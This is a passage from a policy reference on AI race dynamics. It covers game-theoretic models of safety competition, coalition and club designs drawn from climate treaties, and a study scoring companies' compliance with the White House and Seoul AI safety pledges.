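The best-known formal model of an AI race, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), predates all of the pledges. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

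A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is a higher chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

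*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams make recklessness cheaper, because a team that expects to lose anyway has less to spoil by gambling. More enmity makes winning matter more, so safety falls again.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader sets its safety level at only Δ/*e*, where Δ is its capability lead over the runner-up. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster, because the runner-up would overtake it if it were any more careful. Adding teams tends to shrink the gap between the top two, so the leader takes more risk.

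When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions than stronger ones. The table gives the chance of disaster in each case when *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2. With these values, the most capable team possible is ahead of the least capable by twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
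|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found some exceptions. If capability matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. With *μ* = 10, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 1.3% to 0.5%. When enmity and *μ* are both low, open information can be safer than private information.

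The result about information is awkward for the White House and Seoul commitments, which both ask companies to publish what their models can do. In this model, publishing would let the leader see how close its rivals are. But the race happens only once. Teams can't respond when they see a rival cut its precautions, and customers, employees and governments have no say, so knowing about a rival can only be a reason to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues also let each team choose the safety level that suits it, without any promise to the others. They suggest that agreements could move the teams away from that outcome, and that building trust between teams would help.

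### Rivalry between states

Countries face the same competitive pressure and can pass it on to their companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on role-playing exercises about AI races. In most of them, states raced through companies by backing them, funding them or buying their services. Role-play is weak evidence of what governments will do, but these results fit the way American companies talk. In submissions to the US government in March 2025, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

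*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes both companies. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety oversight to win the AI race. If every country acts on this belief, they all drop their safeguards and none is more secure, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Abiri also argues that a country wouldn't gain much even if it deregulated alone. If so, the payoff of 5 that the game gives a lone cheat is too high.

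Abiri says the policy depends on three false promises. One is that speed produces a lasting lead. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. The speed with which GLM-5.3 nearly caught up with Mythos also suggests that leads do not last. Another promise is that safeguards slow companies down a great deal. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and often help innovation, citing environmental standards for cars. He notes that much of the research concerns environmental regulation and, like Vogel and Kagan's findings, may not carry over to AI.

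The last claim is that deregulation makes a country safer. Abiri thinks it leaves countries less safe, by making cyberattacks and disinformation easier now, spreading the means to make biological weapons later, and eventually leading countries to deploy systems they can't control. The evidence here is thinner, because the worst of these harms haven't happened.

The quick spread of AI abilities seems to me the strongest part of the argument, but it has limits. Models a few points apart on tests may differ more in practical use. A lead of a few months could also matter a great deal if AI began to speed up its own development, which is the possibility that worries people who want to race.

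In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best argument for racing. He thought the United States should stay well ahead so that it could use part of its lead to slow down for safety at the critical moment without being overtaken. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would choose to slow down when the time came. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, although they think it may feel compelled to if Americans keep saying that it is.

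In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises used to justify a race to superintelligence but conclude that states should not race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has reason to attack before the project is complete, and losing control of the system would be disastrous for the state that built it. Even a successful project could give whoever controlled the system enough power to end democracy at home. On these assumptions, states would rather hold back together than race, so they face a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game.

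Katzke and Futerman think verification could sustain such an agreement because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Dasdan thinks AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because civilian and military AI are inseparable. Dasdan seems closer to the truth for now, since the most capable models are commercial products and the chips that train them also serve ordinary customers.

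### What the winner gets

The bleakest results come from models in which the winner takes nearly everything. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game of this kind to study how people and language models behave. A developer earns 1.4 more in every round by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, and the winner collects a prize of 100. A race lasts nine rounds on average, so the prize is worth several times what a developer could earn along the way. The payoffs in a game like this already reward cutting corners, so finding that players do it is little evidence that real companies face the same temptation.

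Askell and colleagues doubted that being first matters so much. Companies that arrive later can learn from the leader's research, wait until the rules are clearer and adapt more easily, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. They also thought AI might be a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead with no finish line. A company in a perpetual race still wants to hurry, especially if its rivals are close behind, but it can recover from losing a round. It also has a longer future in which others can punish it, so *δ* is higher.

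*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both. A safe win is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. By the paper's formulas, if the states are equally matched and the winner takes all (*W* = 1), a mutual pause is stable once each state thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. A state would pause while its rival raced only if it thought a catastrophe would be about 8.9 times as bad. Between those figures the states are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does.

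If *W* is 0.7, so that the loser still gets something, the two figures drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. A smaller prize makes a pause easier to keep, and even when the winner takes all, states don't have to race if they fear the catastrophe enough. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the change.

### Close rivals and distant ones

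All the games so far have treated the players as equals or drawn their abilities from the same range. Real developers differ, and it isn't obvious whether that makes them safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader is safer when its lead is bigger. But in Roussel and colleagues' model, a gap makes the state behind the obstacle to a pause. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The leader will pause even against a racing rival if it thinks a catastrophe is about as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard will join the pause only if it thinks a catastrophe is about 3.7 times as bad as that, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. A pledge to pause can therefore make sense for a careful leader without persuading its rival to join.

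A lead does at least allow time for a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind, which at the start gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower gains less from these ideas as it gets closer, so it takes twelve months to catch up. On these assumptions, a leader could promise a delay of several months and keep its place, and the fear that a short pause would immediately put a rival ahead is exaggerated.

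This protection weakens over time, though, because both countries go on adding computing power during a pause, so a country that secretly resumed work would advance faster than it could have at the start. After 24 months the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. Gan calculates that voluntary cooperation holds while the time left to respond is at least 6.9 months, and that the time left drops below that threshold 18.9 months into the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the countries gain by cooperating, so a promise could become impossible to keep even if neither country had changed its mind.

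More equal rivals have even less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan describes the example as illustrative, and when the agreement fails depends heavily on assumed values. The growth of computing power is a safer assumption than the rest, and it also affects pauses between companies, because a company's pause commitment does not cover its chip purchases.

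### Cheating that nobody sees

Detection mattered in the repeated game, and outsiders can check whether a company has published a safety framework far more easily than whether it ran the tests properly. Competition should therefore first erode the promises that are hardest to check, and a company can keep publishing impressive documents while it cuts corners on work that outsiders can't easily see.

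*To regulate or not* (2019) models a repeated race in which teams share the market in proportion to their speed, but a team that skips safety may be found out and then sells nothing that round. Suppose one of two teams skips safety and works twice as fast. If it isn't caught, it wins two thirds of the market, compared with half if both had been careful. Skipping safety therefore raises its expected share for that round unless the chance of discovery is at least one in four. If precautions also cost money, the chance must be higher still to deter cheating. Few of the pledges made since 2023 include anything that would give outsiders that good a chance of catching a cheat.

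Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where companies see a rival's new model only when it is deployed. A company that abandons the agreed pace can race in secret until then. If safety improves at half of racing speed and a company hides a model for six months, it has a secret lead worth three months of racing when its rival finds out. When the risk is moderate, restraint is stable only if the delay before rivals see a new model is short enough. When the risk is very low, restraint is unstable even with full openness, and when it is very high, companies hold back however long the delay.

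This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to each other. If a company can see a rival speeding up in time to do the same, the rival gains little and has less reason to speed up. Information is dangerous when companies race only once and cannot respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could notice each other's speedups sooner if they let outside evaluators such as METR track their internal progress, and a company might gain from committing to this even if no law required it.

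Faster detection can make companies less willing to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that can each stop for good but aren't sure their rival is sensible enough to do the same. If trust is very low, they race until the disaster happens. If trust is moderate, they might stop at once or never. Quicker news of a rival's decision then tempts each company to wait until the other has stopped, because waiting is less risky. Somewhat better monitoring can therefore break an agreement to stop early, and only much better monitoring restores it. Companies that have promised to pause if their rivals do may wait for each other in the same way.

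## The case for small coalitions by region or theme

A pledge for the whole field has to suit its least willing member, and each member has to trust all the others, but a small coalition can choose whom to include. In the assurance game, a developer with nine rivals needed to believe that each was about 96% likely to be careful. If only three rivals mattered, 87% would be enough. Companies or governments with similar laws and values may already trust each other that much. A small group also has fewer members to monitor and can agree on a narrower promise, which leaves less room to argue about whether someone has broken it.

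The six rivals outside the group still matter, though, because they can take its customers. A developer weighing a precaution alone counted only its own share of the benefit, *b*/*n*. If *k* members each act only as long as the others do, each counts *k* shares, and the condition for taking the precaution becomes

*kb*/*n* + *r* > *c* + *d*.

The group can also raise *r*, the private reward, by giving members something that outsiders can't have. It can lower *d*, the business lost to laxer rivals, by including the closest of those rivals.

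### A badge that outsiders cannot use

Economists call something a club good when many people can enjoy it at once but its owner can keep others out, like an uncrowded toll bridge. Potoski and Prakash (2013) use the idea in *Green Clubs* to explain voluntary environmental programmes, in which firms promise to pollute less than the law allows. Everyone breathes the cleaner air, but only members may display the programme's badge, and one firm's use of the badge doesn't make it less useful to the others. The badge therefore rewards firms for providing a public good.

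A small coalition has value because customers, investors and regulators may want to reward careful firms but can't tell which ones they are. Outsiders may not believe a firm's account of its own good practices, and the firm can change its mind. A joint programme is harder to change and easier to recognise.

Suppose a fully trusted badge is worth 10 to each member of a club, and following the club's rules costs 7. If four of ten members secretly ignore the rules and outsiders learn only the overall compliance rate, the badge is worth 6. The six honest members now lose 1 each, so they leave or stop following the rules, and the badge becomes worthless. A club with easy entry and no checks tends to attract firms that ignore its rules, because a firm with a bad record gains more from looking respectable than a firm that everybody already trusts.

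Checks can prevent the collapse. If the club catches and expels a cheat with probability *q* before the cheat benefits from the badge, cheating brings an expected 10(1 − *q*) and honesty brings 3. Cheating therefore brings no more than honesty when *q* is at least 0.7, the cost of keeping the rules divided by the value of the badge. If the badge is worth little more than that cost, the club would have to catch nearly every cheat unless it could impose a further penalty.

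Potoski and Prakash call such mechanisms "swords" and list three: outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. The Seoul pledge relies on disclosure, the 2026 White House accord relies on auditors, and neither includes sanctions. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, which compares the rules of more than 400 programmes, concludes that weak monitoring lets members shirk even where standards are strong, and that outsiders have trouble telling good programmes from bad ones.

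Strict rules also keep firms out. Nash's *Government Clubs* found that the government programmes offering the most relief from regulation tended to have the fewest members, and attributed this to how agencies had designed them. A small strict club may still do more good than a large lax one. Ten members that each reduce a risk by 5 units achieve more than forty that each reduce it by 1. But if the ten were already that careful before they joined, the club has changed nothing. A programme whose members start out less careful can do more good if it makes them improve.

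More members make a badge better known, but once every firm has it, it no longer shows which firms are leading. Some programmes deal with this by awarding several grades. An AI coalition could award a basic grade for publishing test results and a higher one for letting outsiders repeat the tests.

A club's organisers can also cheat. Because reputations change slowly, they can earn one for strictness and then quietly loosen the rules. Potoski and Prakash suggest giving outsiders a say in rule changes, requiring a large majority for them, or having another body certify the programme. Anthropic could drop its pause commitment without anyone else's agreement because the commitment was in its own policy. In a club that required a two-thirds vote to change the rules, it would have had to persuade other members or give up the club's badge.

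### Barrett's self-enforcing treaties

A badge won't persuade a government or company that doesn't care about its reputation. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) studied treaties that no authority can force countries to join and that offer members nothing except each other's restraint. He found that when many countries shared a resource, such treaties could do little to improve on what countries would achieve by acting separately.

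The example of ten developers from the start of this reference shows why. The precaution costs its user 3 and gives every developer 1. A coalition of four looked fragile only because we assumed that the other three would carry on after one left. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, assumes instead that the remaining members do whatever is best for them jointly. Three members would each gain 3 at a cost of 3, so they have no reason to continue. A member that left would then get nothing instead of the net 1 it gets in the coalition, so it stays.

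But a fifth developer won't join, because it already gets a benefit of 4 as an outsider and would net only 2 as a member (5 minus the cost of 3). The coalition therefore stops at four, the smallest size at which acting together is worthwhile. In this model, that size is always the smallest whole number greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the benefit each party gets when one party takes it. The table shows what happens when the cost changes and the benefit stays at 1.

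| Cost of the precaution | Size of the stable coalition | Total gain with that coalition | Total gain if all ten acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3 | 4 | 28 | 70 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Everyone joins only in the last row of the table, where there is almost nothing to gain. A coalition is stable only if losing any one member would make it collapse. When a precaution is useful and takes little effort, two members are enough to make it worthwhile, so no one else is needed. Barrett's examples include a case where at most two countries can sustain full cooperation and one where 150 can. In the second, each country gives up 149 to gain 150.

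The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, seems to contradict Barrett because nearly every country is a member. He replies that rich countries wanted to ban the chemicals whatever others did, so the treaty's contribution was to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to non-members. It did this partly by restricting trade with them. India held out until 1992, when it was losing potential trading partners and could expect payments if it joined, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

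Barrett also found that his result hardly changes if every member keeps its promises, because free riding by outsiders still limits cooperation. Verification, which many people regard as the main thing missing from the AI pledges, deals only with members that cheat, so even perfect audits of four careful developers wouldn't give the other six a reason to sign.

His model makes some restrictive assumptions: all the parties are identical, each chooses only between acting and not acting, and there is only one agreement. Theorists have relaxed these assumptions and found a few ways to avoid its result.

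The length of an agreement can affect how many countries join it. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, reports that under common assumptions at most three countries join a climate agreement. Members of a short agreement invest too little in clean technology, because a country that has already invested will get a tougher limit in the next negotiation. This underinvestment also hurts outsiders. If a coalition prefers a long agreement when it is large and a short one when it is small, a country that stays out may cause the agreement to be short, so it has more reason to join. An AI coalition might similarly offer a long commitment only if certain rivals sign.

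Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that if there is a threshold beyond which catastrophe follows, and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs, countries only need to coordinate, because the threat of catastrophe gives each of them a reason to comply with the treaty. This resembles the assurance game. But nobody knows where such a threshold lies for AI, and a company that thinks the threshold is far away has little reason to stop when others do.

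The number of players also matters. Nordhaus calculates that if ten identical countries could choose how much effort to make, they would split into five pairs. Because each pair would take account of the damage to both its members, total effort would reach a fifth of the ideal, compared with a tenth if each country acted alone. By the same arithmetic, four countries in two pairs would reach half, and 200 countries in pairs only a hundredth. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* describes a similar finding by Osmani and Tol that a second treaty helps noticeably when there are few players but hardly at all when there are many. Frontier developers are few, so two or three overlapping coalitions among them could do far more than the same number would among the world's governments.

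### Nordhaus's climate club

Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed changing the payoffs through a climate club, whose members agree on a minimum domestic carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), he divided the world into 15 regions and let each decide whether joining served its own economic interest. He tested 44 combinations of four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%, looking for a coalition that no group of regions would want to leave or join.

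| Carbon price per ton of CO₂ | Regions joining with no tariff | Regions joining with a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 0 | All 15 at 2% or more |
| $25 | 0 | 9 at 1%, all 15 at 2% or more |
| $50 | 0 | About 3 at 2%, in shifting groups; 13 at 6% |
| $100 | 0 | About 4 at 9%, in shifting groups; never all 15 |

Without a tariff, no country joined at any carbon price. Nordhaus also started the model with a coalition of the countries that had accepted binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Without penalties for outsiders, that coalition collapsed in every simulation.

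Nordhaus illustrates the tariff's effect with the United States, supposing that the other rich countries have already joined at $25 a ton. With no tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4% tariff, it is $44.1 billion a year better off inside. Most of the change is the $36.7 billion it gains by charging others the tariff, and the remaining $15.6 billion is a loss it avoids. Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and that governments would amend trade law to forbid it. If outsiders did retaliate, much of the reason to join might disappear.

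The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because cutting emissions gets much more expensive as the price rises, while the tariff costs outsiders no more than before. Few regions join, so few charge the tariff, and staying out becomes even easier. AI coalitions probably face a similar limit. A mild penalty for outsiders might be enough for a group that asks members to publish test results, but one that asks members to delay a model for months would need a severe penalty.

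Nordhaus calls the tariff an external penalty because it comes from outside the problem the club is trying to solve. An external penalty lets members punish a cheat without dropping their own precautions, which was the only punishment available in the repeated game between developers. An AI club could withhold advanced chips, government contracts, or access to a large market. But in Nordhaus's model a small tariff benefits the country that charges it, whereas a country that refuses to sell chips loses the sale, so members would be tempted to make exceptions.

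Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubts that strong trade penalties would be credible or legitimate. He recommends separate but linked agreements for individual gases. Nordhaus says that a club should be tied to trade only if the benefits justify the risk to an open trading system.

### Overlapping groups and regions

The best-known case for coalitions in AI policy relies more on speed than on penalties. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, opposes a single world regulator for AI, arguing that the technology changes too quickly and governments disagree about too much. It instead proposes many overlapping groups, like the internet's many routes between two points, so that if one fails or stalls the others carry on. Different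 groups can also try different rules and see which work.

Their main example is the G7, a group of rich democracies. Its members took up AI in 2016 and passed the work to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD adopted principles in 2019 that the larger G20 later drew on. In 2023 the White House pledge became a basis for the G7's Hiroshima code, and dozens of other governments then joined a "Friends Group" to support it. Kerry and colleagues argue that the G7 could move quickly because its members were like-minded, had the expertise and were home to many of the companies. This is good evidence that a small group can write a text that others will endorse, but it doesn't show whether developers behave differently as a result.

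Louisa Tomar, of the Center for International Private Enterprise, makes a more commercial argument in *A case for regional AI governance* (Diplomatic Courier, April 2026). She writes that global talks, most recently in New Delhi, have produced principles but few enforceable rules. She thinks regional bodies such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) are better placed to build trust, reduce uncertainty about future rules and make them cheaper to comply with. Governments and small firms could then invest with more confidence and build products for local languages and labour markets.

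The earlier arithmetic about cars partly supports this, because ten countries with a common rule make up a larger strict market than any one of them. But that helps only if the rule is binding, which a voluntary guide isn't. Tomar also wants regional governance to focus more on creating markets than on constraints, which could make it popular with members without making anybody's models safer. She says regional bodies already appear to do better, but offers no evidence.

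### States, companies and single harms

Governments can turn a shared promise into law, and they control the tariffs, contracts and export licences needed to impose an external penalty. But a coalition of states may not include any frontier developers.

A coalition of companies controls the models directly and has few members to monitor. Companies also share a reputation, since an accident at one can frighten the customers of all. Potoski and Prakash find that the firms with the most to lose from this tend to found industry programmes. But such programmes may also exist to persuade governments that regulation is unnecessary. Barrett adds that firms can sign contracts that courts will enforce if the law allows them to cooperate, an option that sovereign states mostly lack. But if the law treats their cooperation as collusion, they may not be able to negotiate openly at all. An agreement among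 rival developers to release models more slowly is much closer to collusion than an agreement to share information about attacks.

A coalition around one harm can include both governments and companies. Barrett's advice about gases suggests why this might work. A country that won't accept limits on one gas can still accept them on another, so disagreement over the hardest issue doesn't prevent agreement on the others. A promise to label AI-generated videos of candidates is easier to check than a promise to be responsible. The risk is that members will choose the harms that are easiest for them to address.

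The amount of free riding also depends on which harm a coalition targets. A fake video in a national election mostly hurts that country's voters, so a country or region that acts to prevent it keeps most of the benefit. A filter against biological weapons benefits people around the world. Regional coalitions therefore have a much better chance of succeeding with harms that stay in the region.

### What small groups may get wrong

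Having many groups gives companies and governments more chances to avoid the strict ones. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) describes several kinds of this "forum shopping", including moving an issue to another body, leaving a body, creating a new one, and playing several off against each other. It notes that leading AI firms sent representatives to the OECD's expert group but didn't seem to give UN forums the same priority. Large companies have the staff to choose among forums. Kerry and colleagues concede that if national rules diverge, companies can exploit the differences and start a race to the bottom. Brookings lists Meta and Microsoft among its donors.

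Forum shopping can also help. Weak states use it to challenge arrangements that powerful ones prefer, and a new body can make progress where an old one is stuck. Competition between certificates sometimes raises standards. In forestry, environmental groups created a demanding certificate, the industry responded with its own, and criticism then led the industry to tighten it, though not enough to satisfy the critics. This only works if someone compares the certificates, and most buyers of AI have no easy way to do that.

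China is creating an alternative forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025. It is open to any state, without a test of its values. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared its proposed design with 14 other AI bodies and instruments. They argue that groups with a values test accept a small membership to gain cohesion, while open groups accept thin norms to gain breadth. They scored the groups on a scale from rights and safety (negative) to sovereignty and development (positive). The four that screen members by values scored between −1 and −1.5, and the four open to every state scored between 0 and +2.

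Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, however. The BRICS group of emerging economies and the African Union also have limited membership, and they scored +2 and +1.5. A small group pursues the goals its members share, which may be access to AI rather than caution about it.

A small group's commitments can weaken as it grows. The OECD's AI recommendation had 47 adherents in 2024, nine of them from outside the organisation, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Hiroshima Friends Group includes 54 states and the European Union, but it describes itself as supporting the spirit of the Hiroshima process, which is a much weaker commitment than following the code.

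A weak agreement that everybody joins can be worth more than a strict one that few join. In the example with ten developers, a coalition of four produced a total gain of 28, against 70 if everyone acted. A milder version of the precaution, adopted by all ten, would do better than the coalition if it achieved more than 40% of the full gain. Barrett later argued that countries will often prefer a "broad but shallow" treaty for this reason. He had to relax his assumptions about what the remaining members do when somebody leaves, because under his original assumptions six developers would stay out of the milder agreement too.

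Groups without the United States or China have the most serious problem, because most frontier developers are in those two countries. Kerry and colleagues write that no broad consensus on military AI is possible unless the two agree first. A region without frontier developers can still set conditions on models sold there and act against local harms without waiting for either country. But it can't do much about a model that another country trains and keeps for its own use.

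One response is a small coalition that starts with the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the two countries lead a group of states that would halt progress toward superintelligence. They would be the first members of its governing council, and the draft limits the number of parties so that the agreement can adapt quickly. The coalition would still have few members to monitor, but it would lack shared values and legal traditions. The United States and China would therefore have to rely on inspections, and each would need to verify the other's compliance independently.

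Such an agreement would also exclude most of the people it affected. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that only 7 of the 193 UN member states had taken part in all seven of the main AI governance initiatives, and that 118, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none. Kerry and colleagues accept that small groups need to bring in more governments to be legitimate. But countries that join after others have written the rules can only choose whether to adopt them, having had no say in how strict they are.

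## Whether signatories do what they promised

Many arguments about pledges depend on whether outsiders can tell who is keeping one. The White House named nobody to check whether companies kept its 2023 pledge. Two years later, Wang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford scored the sixteen signatories using what the companies had published. The Seoul pledge is easier to check because each company promised to publish a particular document by a particular date.

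### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

The White House text doesn't define what counts as keeping the promises, so Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the text. For example, they split the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws into two questions, asking whether the company offers bounties or prizes for finding weaknesses in its models and whether its existing bug bounty programme covers its AI systems.

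A company got a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what the question asked. The researchers used nothing published after December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the pledge.

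The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only in July 2024, a year after the first companies. Scores varied as much between promises as between companies.

| Promise | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 1 |
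| Report publicly on models | 64% | 0 |
| Research societal risks | 55% | 0 |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 0 |
| Red-team models | 35% | 6 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 23% | 10 |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, though the paper gives two sets of figures. The abstract reports an average of 17%, with eleven companies at zero. The detailed scores, which the table follows, average 23%, with ten at zero. The figures differ because Palantir, a data analytics company, has zero in the introduction but all three points in the detailed scores. The overall average of 53.3% can be reproduced only if Palantir has those points, so 23% is probably the intended figure.

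A company can score zero here even if its models are hard to steal. Developers have their own reasons to guard their weights, and describing their defences in detail could help an attacker. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they have little to guard. But each of the three points went to at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed something without much risk.

Silence about bounties is harder to excuse, because a bounty for reporting flaws works only if people know about it. Eight companies showed no sign of having one that covered their AI systems.

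The 92% average for marking AI-generated content is inflated by the many companies that got full marks because they don't make audio or image models. The eight that do make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other promise. Six of those eight sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. They had helped write its technical standard for labelling where content came from, so they had something specific to adopt.

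### Did joining a club make companies careful?

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded it in July 2023, the same month as the first White House pledges, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Early signatories also scored higher, with an average of 69% for the seven companies that signed in July 2023 and 45% for the eight that signed that September.

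These are nearly the same finding, because the first seven signatories were the six future Forum members and a smaller company, Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the average for the companies that signed in September. If signing early made companies more careful, or just gave them more time to publish, Inflection should have benefited too. One company is weak evidence, but excluding the Forum members, there is no sign that signing early helped.

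Membership could have helped. The Forum publishes technical reports partly meant to make voluntary commitments easier to keep, and its members have agreed to share information about risks. The four founders averaged 78% and the two companies that joined ten months later scored 67% each, which is consistent with benefits that build up over time. The scoring also favoured members slightly. One of the 30 points was for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and Wang and colleagues awarded it largely for membership of this one. Without that point, the gap between members and non-members would shrink only from 34 percentage points to 32.

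The more likely explanation is that careful companies with plenty of resources joined first. The White House designed the pledge around companies like the Forum's founders, and the July 2023 version named their models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that mostly builds business software on top of other people's models has less to red-team and report. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' ordinary business was closer to the pledge's terms. The founders may also have set up the Forum because they were already doing this kind of work.

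Somebody could test this by scoring what Amazon and Meta had each published before and after joining the Forum. Wang and colleagues scored every company only once, at the end of 2024, so their data can't separate the two explanations. At most, Forum membership is a badge, like those of the environmental clubs, that shows outsiders which companies publish more about safety.

### What the scores can't show

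A company can keep a promise without publishing any evidence. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek, which didn't sign the White House pledge, has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks but hasn't disclosed the tests. A study like this one would give it no credit for that work.

Points can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something contrary elsewhere. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

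The companies judged themselves even more generously. Wang and colleagues did not accept Meta's claim that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information with other companies and governments. They also did not accept Salesforce's claim, which cited a bug bounty programme without specifying that it covered the company's AI.

The hardest question is what the companies would have done without the pledge. All sixteen reported what their models could do, but a company has to do that to sell the models. The automated part of the researchers' search also covered company actions from the start of 2023, six months before the first signatures, so a company could earn a point for something it did before signing.

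Measuring the pledge's effect would require scoring the companies before they signed and comparing their progress with that of similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues suggest the easier step of having each signatory report after six months what it has done about each promise and whether the promise changed anything. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken on them, though Anthropic itself decided which actions counted.

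The 53% is best understood as the share of the pledge for which companies had published some evidence. Actual compliance could be higher, since companies keep some work private, and the effect of the pledge is almost certainly smaller. An earlier check had similar results. In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information, public reporting and letting outsiders report flaws.

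### Counting the Seoul frameworks

The sixteen companies that signed at Seoul had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their frameworks. A few had published one before Seoul, so the deadline mattered mostly to the others. Four more companies signed later.

Several signatories met the deadline at the last moment. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from Paris during the summit, Wildeford lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Google DeepMind updated its own at about the same time. The deadline probably affected when they published, since so many companies are unlikely to have finished in the same few days by chance. But they may have been planning to publish anyway.

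In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents, showed that seven signatories had published no framework. Two more had published documents that fell short of one: IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices. The other eleven of the twenty had a framework, though xAI's was still a draft.

By December 2025 the count had reached twelve, because the chipmaker Nvidia had published one. METR still listed six signatories with nothing:

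- 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, from China
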